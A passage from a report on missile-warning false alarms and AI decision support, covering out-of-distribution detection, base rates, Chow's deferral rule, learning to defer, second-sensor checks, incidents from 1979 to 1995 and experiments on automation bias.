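Mittag and colleagues warn that later detectors may become tuned to the faults included in their published test. They advise testing on whole families of anomalies that the developers have not used, which applies Lee and Kang's remedy to faults. Developers of a warning system could ask an outside group to prepare such a family and keep it secret until the design is finished. Those inputs would be new to the developers, though not to the group that prepared them.

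### General-purpose models

All the detectors described so far compare an input with a limited set of examples. Large language models, and multimodal models that also accept images, have broad general knowledge, which might help them explain an odd input that appears in no training set for the task.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* tests a simple version of this idea on eight models that match images with written labels. Given only the names of the 1,000 known classes, the models missed an average of 77.8 per cent of the 655 stray images. The researchers then added names of things outside those classes, so that the models could match an image to one of them. A list drawn from a dictionary lowered the average to 74.6 per cent, and a language model's list of about 19,600 close relatives of the known classes lowered it to 58.6 per cent. When the researchers supplied the correct names, the average fell to 13.8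 per cent, and the best model missed 6.0 per cent.

The models could usually distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray once the list included "Denison barb". Similarly, a written specification can deal with the moon once it mentions the moon. The language model's list was much better than the dictionary's, but it achieved less than a third of the improvement that the correct names made possible.

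Longer exchanges with a model may not improve results much on tests of this kind. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) used a multi-round conversation with a multimodal model to help detect unfamiliar images. With ImageNet-1k as the familiar collection, its error rate on far inputs was 0.93 percentage points lower in one setting and 0.58 lower in another than that of an earlier method, which asks a language model to suggest likely unfamiliar inputs.

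Robotics researchers have studied what a machine should do after it detects something unusual. Reasoning models can take seconds to answer, and a flying drone may have to react sooner. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, a multimodal model identifies what could go wrong and where the robot could safely go. If a fast monitor then detects a problem, a planner finds a route to one of those places that avoids areas that look dangerous. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a real quadcopter.

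A warning centre could divide the work in a similar way. Each evening, a general-purpose model could list what might disturb the sensors that night, such as the time and direction of moonrise, rocket bodies about to re-enter, solar flares and the migration forecast. When an alarm sounded, officers would then have likely explanations without waiting for the model. But they might accept a listed explanation too readily, and the list would not help if the model had left out the real cause.

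A model also has to recognise when it cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no answer, lacked necessary details or rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, reducing abstention by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Current models are much more capable, so these scores do not describe them, but the result shows that a model can improve at solving problems while getting worse at recognising which ones it should not answer.

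A test of abstention needs two scores, because a model that always abstains would make no wrong claims but would be useless. For a warning system, the test would have to count the harmless inputs that the model reported as threats and the clear cases, including real attacks, that it unnecessarily passed to someone else.

### Testing whether a model could identify the moon

A current model given the sentence "a radar in Greenland reported missiles in October 1960" will probably answer that the moon caused it. This doesn't show that it could have worked out the answer, because the Thule alarm, Petrov's alarm and the herring are all described in books and on websites that were almost certainly in its training data. Removing the names and dates would help only a little, because anyone who knows the story would still recognise a slow object that rises over the horizon and fills an Arctic radar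 with echoes.

A better test would give the model the radar's raw measurements and change the physics so that a remembered answer would be wrong. For example, the radar could have an unfamiliar pulse rate and be on an imaginary planet with a moon 250,000 kilometres away. The model would have to calculate where that moon's echo would appear and compare the result with the data. Researchers could also let the model request another measurement. In the earlier example, a radar sending 27 pulses a second showed our own moon at a range of 1,332 kilometres. At 25 pulses a second, the moon's echo would appear at 666 kilometres, while a real object at 1,332 kilometres would still appear there. The moon's two readings together fit a true distance of about 84,600, 234,500 or 384,400 kilometres, or others at the same spacing. The moon's average distance is 384,400 kilometres. If a model requested the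 change in pulse rate and correctly predicted its effect, that would be good evidence of inference.

The test would also need cases in which "the moon" is the wrong answer. In some, the moon would be below the horizon, and in others, a real missile would rise at the same time as the moon. A model that attributed every odd echo to the moon would fail these cases, and that failure would matter more than a false alarm. The question also should not hint at the answer. For example, "What harmless object could this be?" implies that the object is harmless.

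A model that gets ten out of ten cases right could still have a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would need about 60 successes without a failure to support a claim that the rate is at least 95 per cent. The cases would have to involve many different causes, because 60 versions of moonrise would test only one of them.

Researchers could avoid the problem of memory more completely by training a model only on text written before October 1960. Such a model could have learned that the US Army bounced a radar signal off the moon in 1946 and how pulse radars measure distance, but it could not have read about the Thule alarm. If it connected these facts when given Thule's data, that would be strong evidence that broad knowledge can make up for a gap in a specification. A failure would be harder to interpret, because so little usable text survives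 from before 1960 that the model would be much weaker than current ones. Events that occur after a current model's training ends offer a more practical test, as long as the model cannot look them up.

Training can't teach a model to identify a source that nobody has described. A model trained on everything published by the early 1990s could not have recognised the sound that herring make, because biologists had not yet described it. It could still have detected that the sound didn't match any known engine or propeller and suggested recording local animals. A fair test should give credit for such an answer. Petrov, for example, correctly judged that the alarm was false without identifying sunlight as the cause.

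## When to defer: base rates, costs and time

Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because he already thought a surprise attack unlikely. A system that can report, dismiss or defer needs a similar starting estimate of how likely a threat is. It also has to account for the harm each mistake would cause and how long it can wait. American records from the late 1970s and early 1980s show how often a missile-warning system faced this choice.

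### Counting the alarms

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's yearly counts of conferences. The routine display conferences dealt with changes to the sensors and with detections that were neither threatening nor ambiguous.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
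|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The two kinds of display conference total nearly 19,000, but this is not a count of false alarms. About 95 per cent were routine, and many of those presumably followed real Soviet test launches, since NORAD monitored and recorded every launch it detected, even when intelligence had predicted it.

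The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it doesn't show that the system was getting worse. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 doesn't prove that the system improved, since, according to Marsh, NORAD's commander had become likely to stop the process before that stage if the sensor site reported nothing.

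Nobody seems to have published how many of these conferences had natural causes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that all 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 followed either the detection of "some physical phenomenon" or a change to the sensors. That description could cover a Soviet test, a sunlit cloud or a repositioned satellite.

More is known about the threat assessment conferences, and none of the known causes was natural. The four that Hart and Goldwater listed followed a falling rocket body, simulated data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. A fifth, on 21 June 1978, followed a warning that NORAD traced to a computer mistake at a radar in North Dakota. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, described it in a White House memo (Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*) as the third such conference that year. NORAD's table shows only two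 for all of 1978, so either the table is incomplete or Odom and NORAD were counting different things.

The level of a conference is also a poor measure of how worried people were. On 3 June 1980, all the command posts were already convinced that the data were wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Nobody logged computer and communications faults before June 1980, though NORAD's spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year.

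### How often an alarm is real

The counts matter because the chance that an alarm is real depends on how many false ones accompany each attack. If r is the number of attacks expected per year, s the share of attacks that the system detects and f the number of false alarms per year, then

P(attack | alarm) = rs / (rs + f)

Suppose people expect one attack in 10,000 years, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises one false alarm a year. Then rs is 0.000099, and about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The table changes one or two of these inputs at a time.

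| Attacks expected | Share detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 years | 99% | 1 a year | 1 in 10,102 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 50% | 1 a year | 1 in 20,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 99% | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 102 |
| 1 in 100 years | 99% | 1 a year | 1 in 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 99% | 143 a year | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 days (a crisis) | 99% | 1 a year | 1 in 4 |

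Alarms are unreliable because so many are false, so detecting more real attacks barely helps. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes each alarm about a hundred times more credible. The fifth row uses the average number of display conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983. Threat assessment conferences were about 170 times rarer, so if a real attack would have reached that level, each step of escalation removed many false alarms.

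The attack rate is a guess. The United States has had no nuclear attack in the 66 years since missile-warning radars began operating in 1960, but that record is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one attack every 22 years. The rate also changes. The research organisation RAND notes that analysts generally assume a higher risk of nuclear use in a crisis, partly because leaders may then be readier to act on apparent signs of an attack. An alarm in the last row is more than 2,000 times as likely to be real as one in the first, although the sensors are equally good.

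A system's stated confidence may not account for base rates, costs or time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Odom joined the conference about the rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar had detected. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes how "chilling" it was to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The radar had tracked a real object, so confidence in the equipment was reasonable, but that did not mean an attack was likely.

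### Chow's rule

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for deciding when a recognition system should decline to answer. In its simplest form, the system declines when its highest class probability falls below a set level. The version here allows different costs for the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability of attack, C_F the cost of a false report, C_M the cost of a missed attack and d the cost of deferring. The expected costs are:

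- report an attack: (1 − p)C_F
- dismiss the input: pC_M
- defer: d

The system should defer when d is lower than both of the others, which means when p lies between d/C_M and 1 − d/C_F.

Suppose deferring costs 1 unit, a false report 1,000 and a missed attack 100,000. If an alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, the expected cost is about 1,000 units for reporting it, 10 for dismissing it and 1 for deferring, so the system should defer. With these costs, it should defer whenever the chance of a real attack is between 1 in 100,000 and 99.9 per cent.

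Nobody can measure precisely how bad such outcomes are, but people's behaviour gives some idea. If a possible threat in 1980 had a 1 in 1.4 million chance of being an attack, the example's figures would have justified ignoring it, but NORAD's officers held a conference each time. This makes sense if missing an attack is at least 1.4 million times as bad as holding a conference, which is easy to believe when a conference takes a few minutes of several officers' time.

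The cost d has to include the receiver's mistakes as well as the time. If the officers who receive the case wrongly dismiss one attack in ten, d is high for a real attack because deferring it leaves a one-in-ten chance of missing it.

### When the probability is wrong

The rule needs a reliable value of p, and a trained classifier may not provide one even for familiar inputs. As with the gun detector in Baltimore County, its probabilities are right only if threats are as common in use as they were in training. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless objects gives an input a 99 per cent probability of being a threat. If only one input in a million is a threat, the corrected probability is about 1 in 10,000. Engineers can easily make this correction if they have a reasonable estimate of the base rate.

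A more serious problem arises when the true cause of an input is not on the classifier's list, because the classifier divides all the probability among the causes it knows. Suppose the moon's echo is strong enough that the model gives "missile" a probability of 99.99 per cent, even after the correction. The expected cost of reporting is then only 0.1 units, less than the cost of deferring, so the system reports an attack. The arithmetic is correct, but p is the probability of a missile assuming the cause is on the list, and the rule needs a probability that also allows for unlisted causes.

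Later researchers therefore added a separate term for unfamiliarity. In a simple version, u is the probability that the input comes from something harmless that the model has never learned about. The expected cost of reporting becomes

(1 − u)(1 − p)C_F + uC_F

With u at just 1 per cent, reporting the moon costs about 10 units instead of 0.1. Dismissing it still costs nearly 100,000, because the model assigns a very high probability to a missile. Deferring, at a cost of 1, is now by far the best choice.

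An OOD detector does not give u directly. A conformal p-value of 1 per cent, for example, does not mean that the input has a 1 per cent chance of being familiar. Working out that chance requires another base-rate calculation. Suppose one alarm in ten has an unlisted cause, and the detector flags 80 per cent of those alarms and 1 per cent of the rest. A flagged alarm then has a 90 per cent chance of having an unlisted cause. If only one alarm in 1,000 has an unlisted cause, that chance falls to 7 per cent.

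Nobody knows the true share, but the system should defer in both cases because deferring is likely to do far less harm than reporting. If the share is one in ten, even an alarm that the detector didn't flag has a 2 per cent chance of having an unlisted cause, and the system should defer that one too. When a false report can do this much harm, there is a good case for deferring every alarm at first, as NORAD did with its conferences. The receivers can still use the detector's flag to see which alarms they should particularly doubt.

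### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the receiver as a fixed cost, but people and sensors are better at some cases than others. In an approach called learning to defer, engineers train a system on past cases for which they have three things: the input, the right answer and the receiver's answer. The system learns to estimate both its own chance of error and the receiver's. It defers when

receiver's chance of error + cost of asking < model's chance of error

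with the cost of asking expressed on the same scale as the errors.

Suppose a classifier that separates drones from birds can send a helicopter crew to look. On slow contacts, the classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the crew 5 per cent, and a flight costs as much as a 10 per cent chance of error. Sending the crew is then equivalent to a 15 per cent chance of error, which is better than 20 per cent, so the system sends them. On fast contacts, the classifier is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, so it decides alone because the flight would cost more than the errors it could prevent. A single confidence threshold would ignore which contacts the crew is good at identifying.

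But the deferral policy is also a trained model, so it can receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. If no training case resembled the moon, its training data provide no evidence about how well it or anyone else would handle the moon. The policy may estimate a very low chance of error for the same reason that the classifier is overconfident, especially if both use the same internal features.

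A deferral policy may defer to the wrong receiver. A policy trained in ordinary weather could learn that a second radar resolves most doubtful contacts, and then send contacts caused by a solar radio burst to a radar that the same burst has disturbed. There are no records of how officers handle real attacks, so engineers would have to use exercises, in which people may behave differently.

A fixed check outside the learned policy offers some protection. For example, the system could defer whenever an object's motion fits no known type of missile, however confident the policy is. The system would then fail to defer on an unlisted input only if both the policy and the check missed it.

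### Deferring against a deadline

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Wright estimates that the President would have perhaps 10 minutes to decide whether to launch a response. The former defence secretary Robert Gates gives three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Marsh's calculations leave 13.5 to 20.5 minutes, depending partly on how soon a second type of sensor detects the missile. Marsh assumed that each conference would take about a minute, which is optimistic for people woken in the middle of the night.

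Missiles launched from submarines leave much less time. Marsh assumed a flight of 12 minutes and three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the President would have to decide by the ninth minute. The second type of sensor would confirm the attack after 5.5 to 9.5 minutes. That would leave everyone involved at most 3.5 minutes, and the confirmation could come half a minute after the deadline.

The cost of deferring, d, therefore rises with each minute as options disappear. In the earlier example, d starts at 1 unit. For an alarm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, dismissing costs 10 units, so the system should defer until d reaches 10 and then dismiss the alarm. In the crisis example, where the chance is about 27 per cent, dismissing costs 27,000 units and reporting costs about 730, so the system should defer until d reaches 730 and then report an attack. When time runs out, the same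 sensor data can thus lead to opposite verdicts because people started with different estimates of the danger.

If nobody reaches a verdict by the deadline, the procedure's default applies. In peacetime, the American default was to do nothing irreversible. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the threat assessment conference of 3 June 1980 ended 32 minutes after the first false display, longer than a missile from the Soviet Union would have taken to arrive. The delay was less dangerous than it seems because the officers had thought from the start that the alarm was probably false. But it shows how slowly an organisation can close a case even when its members believe they already know the answer.

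In a crisis, the default could change to treating an unresolved warning as a sign of attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms might lead to war between the United States and Russia. A supplement cites the nuclear-command researcher Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD feared sabotage and jamming enough to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive sign of attack. The model treats an unresolved display conference in the same way. On that assumption, if people defer judgement on whether an attack is under way and then run out of time, the lack of an answer counts as evidence of attack.

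This could happen surprisingly often. Barrett and colleagues' best guess for the average length of a display conference was 3.5 minutes. If we assume the lengths follow an exponential distribution, about 6 per cent last more than ten minutes. American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. At the 1983 rate, a crisis of that length would include about 21 conferences on possible threats, and at least one would probably still be unresolved after ten minutes. Officers might work faster in a crisis, but they might also find it harder to dismiss a possible threat.

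Marsh thought that earlier researchers had exaggerated the danger by assuming that an unresolved alarm would lead automatically to retaliation, when a person would have to order it. The criticism is fair, but it is less reassuring if the people who make that decision have instructions to treat the lack of an answer as bad news. An AI system that defers therefore needs a stated default for each deadline, and its designers should make sure that a command post can't mistake "undecided" for "sensor lost".

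Officers can also slow the rise in d by taking reversible steps. In June 1980, within two minutes of the first false display, Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. This protected the bombers while others checked the data. But an opponent may notice such steps, and they can continue after the reason for them has gone. On 3 June, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

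When a false report does little harm and time is very short, it can be sensible to report before checking. The Nautilus Institute, which published Hayes's analysis of the 2011 American instruction on missile warning, describes a policy of "assured" warning for regional commands that accepts some false warnings in exchange for more time. Soldiers who take shelter unnecessarily lose only a few minutes. The same policy would be more dangerous for warnings to a President, who could start a war by launching missiles in response to a false one.

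### If a real attack looks unfamiliar

One objection to deferring unfamiliar inputs is that it would delay the response to a real attack. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so a detector trained on recordings made in service would probably flag one as strange. An enemy might also make an attack look odd on purpose to gain a few minutes. Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the officers who recognised the false data of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data.

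An unfamiliar input should never count as harmless just because it is unfamiliar. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of harmless inputs. A flag then makes an attack about nine times as likely, raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If the detector also flags 90 per cent of harmless inputs, a flag provides no evidence either way. Such a flag never justifies switching off an alarm, as the dispute over the Vela flash suggests.

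The delay is a harder objection to answer. When a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, there is time for three minutes of checking, and reversible precautions can protect forces in the meantime. There may not be time if the missile comes from a submarine and takes 12 minutes. Testing the detected motion against physics would avoid the delay for a new type of ballistic missile, but not for a weapon that is new in every respect. Designers have to decide in advance whether to accept the delay in that case.

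### If too many cases are deferred

Frequent deferrals could also overwhelm the people who receive them. Brown wrote to Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing "a real alarm to be ignored". In four experiments with a cockpit display that warns of nearby aircraft, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people perform worse on their other tasks. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep relying on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75 per cent, when they would do better to ignore it.

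Whether this happens depends on where in the system deferral takes place. In 1983 NORAD held about ten display conferences a day, including the routine ones. At 3.5 minutes each, they would have taken about half an hour in total. An OOD detector that flagged 1 per cent of one DEW Line radar's decisions would produce 17,000 cases a day. At the same 3.5 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 41 people on duty at all times.

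Raising the threshold until the detector flagged only ten cases a day would make even an excellent detector miss most unfamiliar inputs. Engineers would do better to let other automatic checks deal with most of the flags, or to apply the detector only to inputs that have already caused an alarm. If a detector used in this second way had flagged one in 20 of the 255 possible threats of 1983, the officers would have had about 13 flags that year. But a detector that runs only after an alarm can't help with a real attack that the system has ignored.

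Deferrals also arrive in clusters. A solar burst or a migration can produce hundreds of doubtful contacts within minutes, so even a system that averages ten deferrals a day can overwhelm its reviewers. The system should group contacts that probably share a cause and pass them on as one case, but keep the individual tracks visible in case one is a real missile.

### Setting the threshold from people's answers

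Engineers can also adjust the threshold after deploying a system. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) proposes doing this as experts label the cases that the system defers.

The system begins by sending every input to an expert, who labels it as familiar or unfamiliar. It uses the labels to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold, and adds a safety margin that shrinks as unfamiliar examples accumulate. It then chooses the threshold that defers the fewest inputs while keeping the estimate plus the margin below a limit, such as 5 per cent.

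The system sends experts a random sample of the inputs it accepted, 20 per cent in the experiments, as well as those it deferred. Otherwise, nobody would learn about the unfamiliar inputs it had accepted. The system counts each unfamiliar input found in the sample five times, to account for the four that nobody checked. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true miss rate stays within the limit once the system has seen enough unfamiliar inputs, as long as the data don't change. The margin required by the proof was too cautious to be practical, so their experiments used a smaller one. The miss rate still stayed below 5 per cent when the data were stable.

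In a simulation of the method, experts had to label roughly 354 unfamiliar inputs before the system could accept any inputs by itself. Finding that many meant labelling about 1,770 inputs when 20 per cent were unfamiliar, and about 14,200 when 2.5 per cent were. A hospital that scans thousands of patients might collect enough, but a missile-warning system that encounters one new cause of false alarms a year would need more than three centuries. A moonrise could produce hundreds of echoes in one evening, but they would have the same cause, and the proof assumes independent examples. Randomly checking 20 per cent of decisions would also be a burden, since it would mean about 340,000 checks a day for one DEW Line radar.

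The method suits birds and drones better, since air-defence crews could label many contacts each week. But the kinds of unfamiliar input would change with the seasons and with each new model of drone. When Vishwakarma and colleagues changed the unfamiliar inputs halfway through a test, the miss rate exceeded the limit until the system had collected enough new labels. Using only recent labels helped the system adapt faster but made its threshold less precise. The most cautious version discards its old labels when it detects a change and sends every input to the experts again, so their workload could peak just as an unfamiliar kind of drone appears.

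## Second sensors and people as receivers of a deferred case

Deferring a case helps only if the receiver has evidence or knowledge that the first system lacked. In missile warning, the receiver is usually a different kind of sensor or an officer who can compare several sensors. Either can repeat the first system's mistake, especially when relying on the same data as that system.

### What agreement between two sensors is worth

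A second-sensor check requires confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle. In American missile warning, this is called dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that it had been a critical feature of the system for many years. The two sensors are usually an infrared satellite and a ground radar. If a sunlit cloud fools the satellite, the radar finds no missile to track, while the moon returns a radar echo but has no exhaust plume for the satellite to detect.

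If two sensors raise false alarms independently, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ in a given period, the probability that both do so in that period is p₁p₂. Suppose that in any ten minutes a satellite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and a radar has a 1 in 500 chance. The chance that both raise one is then 1 in 500,000. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods, so this would happen about once every nine and a half years.

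Now suppose that one in ten of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, such as faulty software that processes data from both. If s is the probability of this shared cause, then

P(both) = s + (1 − s)q₁q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances of a false alarm from all other causes. Here s is 1 in 10,000, and the sensors falsely agree about five times a year. If all the satellite's false alarms had a shared cause, there would be about 53 false agreements a year, and the radar's confirmation would add nothing.

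If people expect one attack in 10,000 years and both sensors would detect it, an alarm from both has about a 1 in 1,050 chance of being real when their errors are independent, but only about a 1 in 53,000 chance with the shared cause. Halving every other kind of error would hardly change the second figure, so removing the shared cause would help much more.

Requiring both sensors to agree means that more attacks are missed. If each sensor independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, both detect only about 90 per cent. The check also takes several minutes, because the radar detects a missile later than the satellite does.

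When a second sensor detects nothing, that is useful evidence only if the sensor would have detected an attack. The 2011 American instruction that Hayes analyses rates a type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat could come. Suppose an attack is equally likely from any part of that area and the sensor never misses one within its coverage. The lack of a detection then cuts the odds of an attack by three-quarters at 75 per cent coverage, but by only a quarter at 25 per cent, the bottom of the "yellow" band.

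### November 1979 and June 1980

The best records of such checks come from two faults inside the American system. Neither fault involved a harmless object, so the records are evidence of how people check an alarm, but not of how well a system recognises an unfamiliar input.

On 9 November 1979, the simulated attack shown on NORAD's display also appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive. The agreement between command posts did not confirm an attack, because they all had the same false data. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, though the President was not aboard.

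Forden and colleagues write that American leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw data from the warning satellites, which showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the radar sites reported no attack either, and that low tension with Moscow made people sceptical from the start.

The evidence is less definite than the many accounts that blame a technician for loading a training tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, which could have been a human error, a computer error or both. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. It later built a separate test facility, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, expected new safeguards to prevent a repeat.

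In June 1980, the faulty chip affected only the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and stayed clear, as Defense Secretary Brown explained in a memo to President Carter. When SAC's officers phoned about the missiles on their screen, NORAD's staff could tell them that NORAD had no sign of any. One false display was odd in itself because it showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

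NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack reappeared. New software meant to catch it failed, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. This removed the known fault, but it also gave all the command posts the same information. On 3 June, differences between the displays had helped officers recognise the error, but a fault in the backup might have produced matching false displays.

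The design of the messages had made the fault worse. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. One wrong digit could therefore turn a line test into a false report of an attack. NORAD changed the test message so that it reported only the state of the line.

SAC also changed its response. A U.S. Department of Defense memo from June 1980 held that any missile warning, however unlikely, had to raise the bombers' alert status. By October, according to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's duty officer usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before raising it.

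It is unclear which of these alarms led to the phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the first false display that night appeared at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and a chip that replaced zeros with twos could have produced the 2,200 missiles in the story. The chip doesn't explain the 250 missiles that Brzezinski reportedly heard about first. According to the memoir that tells the story, the alarm ended when Brzezinski's assistant reported that other warning systems showed no launches.

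### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

In 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII that scientists had launched from Andøya, an island off Norway, to study the northern lights. It was what this report calls an overlapping input. Forden and colleagues explain that it closely resembled a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. Its last stage reached a similar speed and height to a Trident's second stage, a spent stage followed at a similar distance, and its nose cone came off at a similar point.

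The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the American Great Plains would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have blinded the radars with nuclear explosions before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

Detecting the rocket with an infrared satellite would not have shown whether it was an attack, because a research rocket has a hot plume too. The useful evidence was about whether a larger attack was under way. Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields, and Forden and colleagues think Russia's leaders almost certainly knew that no missiles had been launched from those fields. This is an inference from the satellites' positions, since Russia has never released official details.

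The satellites could not cover the ocean areas from which submarines might fire, so they provided little evidence against a submarine attack. That may be why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

### When software merges the sensors

Software can weaken a second-sensor check by combining the sensors' results into one verdict. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese research that uses machine learning to merge data from several sensors and identify missiles faster. They argue that an officer who receives only the merged verdict may be unable to trace it to separate sensors. Under time pressure, the officer might accept a high-confidence verdict without checking whether two physically different systems agree.

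The merged figure can hide a conflict between sensors. Suppose an attack and a harmless cause start out equally likely. If a satellite and a radar each provide evidence that favours an attack by about 22 to 1, the combined odds of an attack are about 500 to 1, or 99.8 per cent. The result is the same if the satellite's evidence favours an attack by 10,000 to 1 and the radar's lack of a detection favours a harmless cause by 20 to 1. The sensors conflict only in the second case, and an officer should ask why.

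Merging can reduce noise and keep a system working when one sensor fails. A system can have these benefits and still keep an independent check if it displays each sensor's result beside the merged one. Richter and Tom would regard separate algorithms for each type of sensor as a sign that China had kept such a check. They found little evidence of this in Chinese publications, but acknowledge that outsiders cannot judge secret procedures with much confidence.

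### Experiments on automation bias

People who check a machine's verdict can repeat its error because they rely on it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in a military setting. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

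In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

In the statistical model, people with moderate experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

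Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That is plausible, but changing an answer is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The evidence about experts is also limited, because only 25 of the 9,016 people in the final sample answered both questions about AI correctly.

In a later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

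Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the model's estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. So people sometimes switched to a wrong answer even when they had the evidence in front of them and had already given an answer of their own.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably inflated, because only about half the rounds had correct advice and people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The researchers counted advice as followed only when someone changed their answer, so the figure appears to include people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

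The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how reliable the adviser was. Whether the adviser was human or AI, the cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians treated the two descriptions much the same. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also scored much better in practice, knew more about AI and took part three years later.

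A warning centre differs from these experiments in ways that could make automation bias worse. Participants gave an answer before they received advice, while an officer usually sees the alarm first. Nearly all missile alarms are false, whereas the advice in the experiments was wrong only about half the time. The experiments also didn't test whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no alert. Designers could copy the order used in the experiments by showing reviewers the sensor data and recording their opinion before revealing the machine's result, if time allows.

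### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

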